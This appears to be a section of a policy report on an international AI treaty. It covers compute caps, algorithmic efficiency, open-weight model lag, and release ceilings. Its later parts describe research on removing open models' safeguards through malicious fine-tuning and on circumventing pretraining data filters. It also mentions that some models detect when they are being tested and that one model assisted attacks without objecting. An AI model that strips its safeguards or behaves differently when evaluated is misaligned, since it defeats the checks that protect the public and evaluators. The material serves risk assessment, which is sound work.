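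Even if training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a cap would greatly slow the growth of effective compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Combined with the threefold efficiency gain, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year, or nearly 3,400-fold in three years. Under a fixed cap, only efficiency would keep growing, so effective compute would grow 27-fold over the same period.

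### Newer estimates

The simplest way to measure gains in efficiency is to pick a level of ability and track how fast the least compute used to reach it falls. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher found a median fall of 16-fold a year across ability levels and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold.

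A few odd models can badly distort these numbers. At one ability level, the data implied an implausible 30,000-fold gain per year. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. A commenter on the article objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low. For one particular model, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall over the following year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold.

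Researchers can also fit an equation to the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one score and assumes that

score = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that one company had trained in the same way. With the k from Meta's first Llama family (0.18), b rose by 0.30 a year, so efficiency grew by e^(0.30/0.18), or about fivefold. Their main estimate was sixfold, but it rested on just 12 Llama models, and the uncertainty ran from 2 to 50.

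Anson Ho reviewed all of these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho guessed a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", though different methods agree on a gain of several times a year.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches after three years | Time until it matches a run of 10²⁶ |
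|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Contest with very small models | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 years |
| 3× | 2024 study, pre-training only | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Equation fitted to test scores | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Ho's guess, including post-training | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 20× | Scher's guess for catching up | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

Scher's figure measures how quickly developers match an ability that another model already has. This is easier than reaching a new ability, because they know it can be done and can train on the leading model's outputs. Under a treaty, developers below the cap could catch up quickly with the strongest legacy models, but would then probably slow down because they would have no stronger model to copy. The last rows of the table are therefore most doubtful where they go beyond any model that existed when the treaty began.

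### Whether the gains need ever larger runs

Some of the measured progress may depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At this small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study had implied a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

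Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When the researchers extended this trend to the larger models of 2023, the total gain was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

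Developers adopted both changes years ago. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new methods was these two changes yielding larger gains as training runs grew, and a cap would stop those gains from growing. They write that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A cap could also hide new ideas, since a method that only works well at large scale looks unpromising in a small test.

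*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* supports a low estimate of efficiency gains for small models. It analyses a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Efficiency improved by about 1.6 times a year, or 2.2 times with an allowance for better data.

However, these results come from training runs far smaller than any proposed cap would allow. Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, a millionth of the MIRI draft's limit, and did not test better data or post-training. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Researchers would also adapt to a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability stagnates once compute stops growing, but adds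 that a long-term limit might lead to methods that make ever better use of small runs.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. But the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. A cap would therefore limit the best models much more reliably than it would prevent models from gaining any particular ability.

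Some abilities also stay out of reach longer than others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the best scores that models with a given amount of pre-training achieved on six tests. On four of them, the limits estimated from older models still held for newer ones. In mathematics the limit kept rising. A treaty aimed mainly at abilities with stable limits could rely on a fixed cap for longer, but nobody has shown that designing weapons or breaking into computers is such an ability.

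### What modest training runs have produced

Epoch AI's data include both training compute and a general capability score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, differ by about 8 points on that score.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 122–126, depending on version |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113 |
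| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored within the margin of error of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Grok 4 used far more compute than either and scored slightly lower. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed every model in the table except Grok 4, so at present it would barely limit what an open model can do.

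A cap of 10²⁴ would have allowed only Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 came a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and was nearly as good, with a fiftieth of the compute. It was weak by 2026 standards, which is some evidence that the low cap could work. However, DeepSeek's score rose by 13 points in a year while its total training compute rose by about a quarter, which suggests that models could keep improving under a cap.

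### Distillation and longer reasoning

Small models do so well partly because of distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Google also used distillation to train Gemma 2 9B.

But distillation mostly passes on ability that some model already has, so it can bring a small model close to its teacher but doesn't produce a stronger teacher. Under a treaty, the best models trained before the cap took effect would set a rough limit on how far distillation alone could take a sub-cap model. The longer the parties waited to sign, the higher that limit would be. Open weights also make distillation easier, because nobody can stop a developer from using a downloaded model as a teacher, while the company behind a closed model can refuse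 to serve a rival.

Counting the teacher's compute as part of the student's would be hard to enforce. Scher notes that public information often doesn't reveal whether a developer has used distillation, so inspectors would need to know where the training data came from. A strict rule might also apply to a university that had only used an old model to translate textbooks into Amharic.

Models can also become more capable by computing for longer when answering. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train it to do this well with reinforcement learning. Ho estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from about ten times more pre-training compute. This was a one-off improvement, and the extra computing adds to users' costs each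 time they ask a question.

Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, an open model the company had released about seven and a half months earlier. It was trained with around 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is just under the MIRI cap and a tenth of the compute used to train the older model. In Scher's comparison, however, the newer model cost more to run because it produced many more tokens for each answer. A model like this reduces the compute the developer needs for training but increases what a ministry with few chips needs to run it.

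*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that if dangerous work took a lot of compute at the time of use, perhaps only large data centres could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those. But when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let models attempt a long simulated cyberattack, it estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An ordinary criminal could afford hundreds of attempts at those prices, so the need for compute may not confine dangerous work to large data centres.

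### How far open models are behind

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

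AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model would succeed against a well-protected bank. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

From January to May 2026, open models were an average of four months behind closed models on Epoch AI's general index, or six months if the open model's score had to exceed the closed model's outright. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later gaps of about seven months on a furniture assembly test of visual and spatial reasoning in September, and six to seven months on cyber tasks in October.

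| Test | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter measure) |
| Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they found K3 better at offensive cyber tasks than any other open model they had seen, but still well behind the leading American models, and that it helped with attacks without objecting.

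A six-month lag behind the best closed models doesn't make open models safe, because they keep getting stronger. If the lag stays the same, anyone can do in December what the best closed model could do in June. The open model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October 2026, and Epoch AI found that it could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

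A safe level would have to be a fixed list of things that no released model can do, however good closed models become. A fixed list matters more under a treaty because, once the parties stop larger training runs, the strongest closed models improve more slowly while sub-cap models keep catching up. The gap between them, measured in months, could then shrink to nothing without any developer breaking the cap.

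These measurements are also weak evidence about a strict cap, because they cover the best open models of any size. A model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would be further behind. The closest evidence is an Epoch AI finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, but some of those models were also trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

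### Lowering the cap

If better methods let a legal run produce a dangerous model, the parties can lower the cap. To keep effective compute constant, they would have to lower it as fast as efficiency rose. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years if efficiency tripled each year, and to 10²¹ if it rose tenfold each year.

Nobody knows how fast the cap should change. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year, so a fixed schedule would almost certainly be wrong. The parties could test the strongest models trained near the cap each year and adjust the cap if the results were worrying. But they could test a model only after it was trained, and by then the developer might already have published it.

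A lower cap is also harder to enforce. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about four weeks to reach 3.7 × 10²². Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, in universities and small companies as well as data centres. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible at some point if methods kept improving, for instance if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

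Under a falling cap, the general ability of new open models stays about where it was when the treaty began. Recipients would still benefit from better methods, because a smaller model with the same ability is cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given test score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. A clinic that couldn't afford a model in the treaty's first year might well be able to afford an equally good one in its third.

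The same cap would limit local developers more than the most efficient companies. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others when training smaller models. If the parties lowered the cap to match the most efficient company, a national laboratory using ordinary methods could legally train only a far weaker model. A falling cap could also block narrow projects. The Kyrgyz speech model took at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a cap that started at 10²⁴ and fell tenfold a year would forbid a run of that size in less than four years. Exempting speech, translation and similar uses would be well worth the extra inspections.

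### Restricting research

The parties could instead try to stop the methods from improving. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Nobody can take back methods, just as nobody can take back published weights, and Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

Enforcing this would be much harder than counting chips. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier so far, so other governments might notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its classified laboratories. Monitoring researchers will also achieve much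 less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

Small experiments would be especially hard to detect. The contest described above runs on eight H100s. Some of its tricks work only on small models, but those are the models researchers would be trying to improve under a lasting cap.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict only research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and admit that their agreement as a whole gives up some beneficial capabilities. The restricted research would be hard to separate from work that is useful to the countries the treaty is meant to attract. A university in Kampala with a few dozen chips, for example, has good reason to study how to train a good model with little compute and text, since it has little of either. The same methods would help somebody else to train a dangerous model below the cap.

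Sponsors could offer such universities approved projects on local languages, health or farming, and let them publish the data and the finished models but not general improvements in training. Many governments that asked in Geneva for the capacity to develop AI would see this as a poor substitute. A ban broad enough to stop all progress in efficiency would also make the models more expensive to use. If better algorithms would have cut the price of a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a ministry would be paying 27 times as much as without the ban.

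## Experiments on modifying released models, and where to set a release ceiling

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so a release ceiling has to account for what users will add as well as what the developer put in. Some researchers have measured how much users can add by deliberately making a released model more dangerous. Others have tried to build models that resist such changes.

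### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had expert staff and over a million dollars to spend on computing.

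Some further training easily removed the model's safeguards. It then refused almost no harmful requests and did about as well as before on general tests. It scored higher on many biology tests, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could use a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Extra training in hacking improved gpt-oss very little. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and on simulated networks neither it nor OpenAI's closed model o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures were in general skills such as managing its time and using tools, which OpenAI had already trained extensively.

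Overall, the modified gpt-oss did slightly worse than o3 on OpenAI's own tests and about as well on an outside group's biology tests. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had placed o3 below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model was also below "High".

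This is mildly reassuring about strict caps, because training gpt-oss-120B took about five times the compute the MIRI draft would allow. But OpenAI was judging its own product, with fairly small training sets and simple tools. It also didn't try training the model on the biology texts it had removed from the original training data.

OpenAI argued for release partly on the grounds that other open models were already about as capable. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning can go wrong over time, because each release may add little to the last while the series as a whole reaches a dangerous level. This is another reason for a treaty to use a fixed limit.

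Such tests are rare. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Safeguards that developers add after the main training don't last. Casper and colleagues report that the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training when outsiders test them, although their inventors often claim much more. (A step is one adjustment of the model's weights.)

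A developer can instead remove dangerous material before training starts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per run by the usual rule of thumb. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology texts that people could misuse. The strictest filter discarded 8 to 9% of all documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

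The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as safeguards added after the initial training could withstand.

That is still very little in absolute terms. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the researchers needed 17 hours on two chips. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training is nearly 8,000 times higher, so inspectors would have no reason to notice. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think getting good training material would be harder, since even the fairly harmless dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. That difficulty wouldn't stop a government, though it might stop a lone criminal.

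Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about the missing biology when given a document containing the answer, though the model adds less in such cases because the user could have read the document. Filtering seems to work for knowledge of a whole scientific field but not for tendencies, such as helping with harmful requests. Nobody knows whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Its effect also depends on how it is done. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and the model's biology scores did not visibly suffer.

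Two papers from late 2026 support different conclusions. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing a subject throughout training, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They measured how much medical text was needed to restore a model to the level of an unfiltered one. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, so it might be even greater in a model of useful size. But a single A100 chip, at its rated speed, could train their largest model on two million tokens in under a minute.

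In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model can be removed with little effort. Their runs were short, so filtering may still slow down a longer attempt, but it would be unwise to raise a release ceiling because of it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls safeguards built into open weights promising but early-stage, which still seems right.

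### What novices managed in a laboratory

These experiments measure what a model can answer, but a person might still be unable to use the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless exercises that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, the leading closed models and the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

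Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). AI may have helped a little with individual tasks. For example, 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Using data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

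The result doesn't show that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, and they studied beginners instead of trained biologists, who might get more out of a model because they can spot its mistakes. Hong and colleagues say their figures are not a worst-case estimate.

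The trial provides even less evidence about later models. GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before the trial ended. Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index in January 2026, so the trial is some guide to the open models of that time, if general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology. A negotiator can't use it to predict how much K3 or its successors would help a beginner, let alone an expert.

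Written tests and laboratory work can also give different results. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a model released during the trial, as "High" in biology. A ceiling based on written tests might therefore have blocked a model that gave novices only modest help. That is the better mistake to make, since a release is permanent, but the recipients would go without the model.

### How much users can add

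*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates how much people could improve a finished model. It measures each technique by the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques helped as much as using more than 5 times the original training compute, and some as much as using more than 20 times, usually for under 1% of the training cost. For example, after learning to use a calculator and a search engine, a model called Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train.

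These figures came from other researchers' papers, which tend to feature the tests where a technique does best. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, only helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, so multiplying the factors together would probably overstate the total gain.

The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because developers do most of this work themselves before release. For instance, many open models already include the tenfold gain that Anson Ho estimated for the first reasoning models. OpenAI's hacking experiment suggests that a well-resourced attacker can add much less to such a model.

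A published model can be improved with methods invented after its release. In January 2025, DeepSeek used the outputs of its new reasoning model to teach reasoning to Llama and Qwen models published the year before. A release ceiling should therefore leave a margin for the improvements people could make for as long as they find the model worth modifying.

### Deriving a ceiling

Suppose a developer trains a model with C FLOP and releases it in year t of the treaty. With methods improving by a factor g every year, its effective compute is C × gᵗ, and users then raise that by a further factor u. If danger begins at an effective compute of D, the release is safe only while C × gᵗ × u is no more than D. The ceiling is therefore

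C ≤ D / (u × gᵗ)

If D = 10²⁵ FLOP, u = 10, g = 3 and t = 3, the ceiling is 10²⁵ / (10 × 3³), or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The values of D and u are illustrative, because nobody has measured either. If methods did not improve, g would be 1 and the ceiling would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also the MIRI draft's cap.

A limit of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would be just high enough to admit the *Deep Ignorance* models. Gemma 2 9B, which used nearly twelve times as much compute, would exceed it. But a model trained at the limit in year three would be better than this comparison suggests, because it would match one that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Like a falling cap, the formula keeps the ability of released models constant, in this example well below that of open models anyone can already download.

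The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the year-three ceiling. The range for g is the one to which Ho gives an 80% chance.

| Input | Range | Ceiling in year three (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, what users add | 5 to 20 | 7.4 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²² | 4 |
| D, where danger begins | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²¹ to 3.7 × 10²³ | 100 |
| g, yearly improvement in methods | 2 to 50 | 1.3 × 10²³ to 8 × 10¹⁸ | About 16,000 |

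By year three, g affects the ceiling far more than the other inputs do. Doubling D doubles the ceiling and doubling u halves it, but doubling g cuts it to an eighth. At the start, g has no effect because no time has passed. With these ranges, D is still the most important input after one year, and g overtakes it during the second year.

An error in D would be harder to correct than an error in g. Researchers can re-estimate g every year from new models, and the parties can adjust the ceiling. But the parties may learn that D was too high only when somebody does harm with a released model, which they can't recall.

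OpenAI's test gives a rough lower bound for D. OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, and the modified version stayed below the company's danger level. If OpenAI's judgement was right, D under 2025 methods was higher than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP multiplied by whatever the modification added, at least for the dangers OpenAI tested. D could be 10²⁵ FLOP or much higher.

Existing releases complicate the choice of D. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if users can multiply that by 10, the model's effective compute could reach 5.8 × 10²⁵. If the treaty had taken effect when Moonshot released the model, with D set at 10²⁵, Kimi K2.5 would by this estimate already have been well above D. The negotiators would have had to conclude either that a dangerous model was already public or that D should be higher.

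### A compute ceiling or a capability ceiling

A release ceiling based on training compute has the same strengths and weaknesses as the treaty's cap. It is easy to check, but it restricts a harmless translation model as much as a chemistry model of the same size, and it can miss a distilled model.

Testing what a model can do avoids these mistakes. It also removes g from the calculation at the time of release, since the test result already reflects whatever methods the developer used. The parties still have to decide which abilities are dangerous and leave a margin for what users may add. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a safety buffer, with restrictions starting below the capability level that evaluators consider dangerous.

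Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, should release a yellow one only in stages or to restricted groups, and should withhold a red one. They would judge a model by the greatest capability a well-equipped group could draw from it by modifying it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise calls for testing open models under malicious fine-tuning.

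A treaty would need to change two parts of Tse and colleagues' scheme. They recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, but that standard loosens whenever closed models improve. They also let the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand harm, for example whether firms that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. That makes sense for a release in one country, but if the whole world can download a model, the threshold would have to be based on the least prepared country.

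Testing is slow and expensive, and it is easy to get wrong because there is no standard procedure and some models can now detect when they are being tested. A serious attempt to find the worst case might cost as much as OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend. The universities behind Apertus could hardly afford that for every version, but the treaty's sponsors could. At $2 million a model, testing ten models a year would cost them $20 million.

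The best arrangement is probably to use compute to decide which models need testing. Developers could publish any model below the formula's ceiling without testing, and a model between that ceiling and the cap only if it passed. A model distilled from a stronger one would need testing at any size. Most language and farming projects could then go ahead without delay. An error in D or g would also matter less, because it would change how many models need testing rather than which ones are released.

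### Alternatives to publishing the weights

Some models would fail the tests, but the sponsors might still want to offer them in some form. Each way of doing so denies the recipients something they have asked for.

| Alternative | What the recipient still gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of a strong model, without buying chips | Independence, local control of data, freedom to modify |
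| Narrow model | Independence, and a good tool for one job | General usefulness, and a base for new applications |
| Delayed release | Everything, eventually | Early access, and some of the model's value |

Hosted access suits the sponsors because they can block dangerous requests and reserve the model for members. A health ministry can use a better model than it could run itself, but loses the independence and local control of its records that made open weights attractive. The ministry may be able to fine-tune the model through the provider, though Tse and colleagues note that users can override safeguards through hosted fine-tuning too. A regional centre that several members ran jointly would ease the worry about dependence, but would add another place from which the weights could leak.

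Hosting a model is also less secure if the sponsor publishes a closely related one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Engineers have proposed ways to give users part of a model, or a copy they can't freely use. Casper and colleagues reviewed these methods and found none ready. If the developer withholds a small part of the model, users can often reconstruct it. Locking a model to particular chips requires special hardware. Running a model in encrypted form is practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than K3 has.

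Narrow models carry the least risk. The Kyrgyz speech model, for instance, is useless to someone planning an attack. But a ministry would need a separate model for each task, and local companies couldn't adapt the models for unforeseen purposes. Narrow models also do little for governments that want to develop AI themselves.

A general model with dangerous biology filtered out lies somewhere in between. Most users would notice no difference, but a public-health laboratory tracking an outbreak might. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of general ability because those subjects overlap so much with the material they had removed. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing a model's ability in medicine also did some damage to its ability in biology. The laboratory's scientists could compensate by giving the model the papers they needed, but filtering is an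 incomplete defence because people seeking to misuse the model could do the same.

A delayed release harms the recipients least if the delay is short. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It gave access first to selected security partners, then more widely and online, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start, although the model's ability to attack Firefox still became publicly available.

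How much it helps to delay a release depends on the danger. Companies can repair software in weeks, so a delay of a few months may make a model with hacking skills much safer to publish. Stockpiling vaccines or getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders takes years, so a model that can help with a biological weapon is likely to be just as dangerous after six months. People also keep finding better ways to modify models, so a delay makes a release safer only if better defences raise D faster than new methods raise u.
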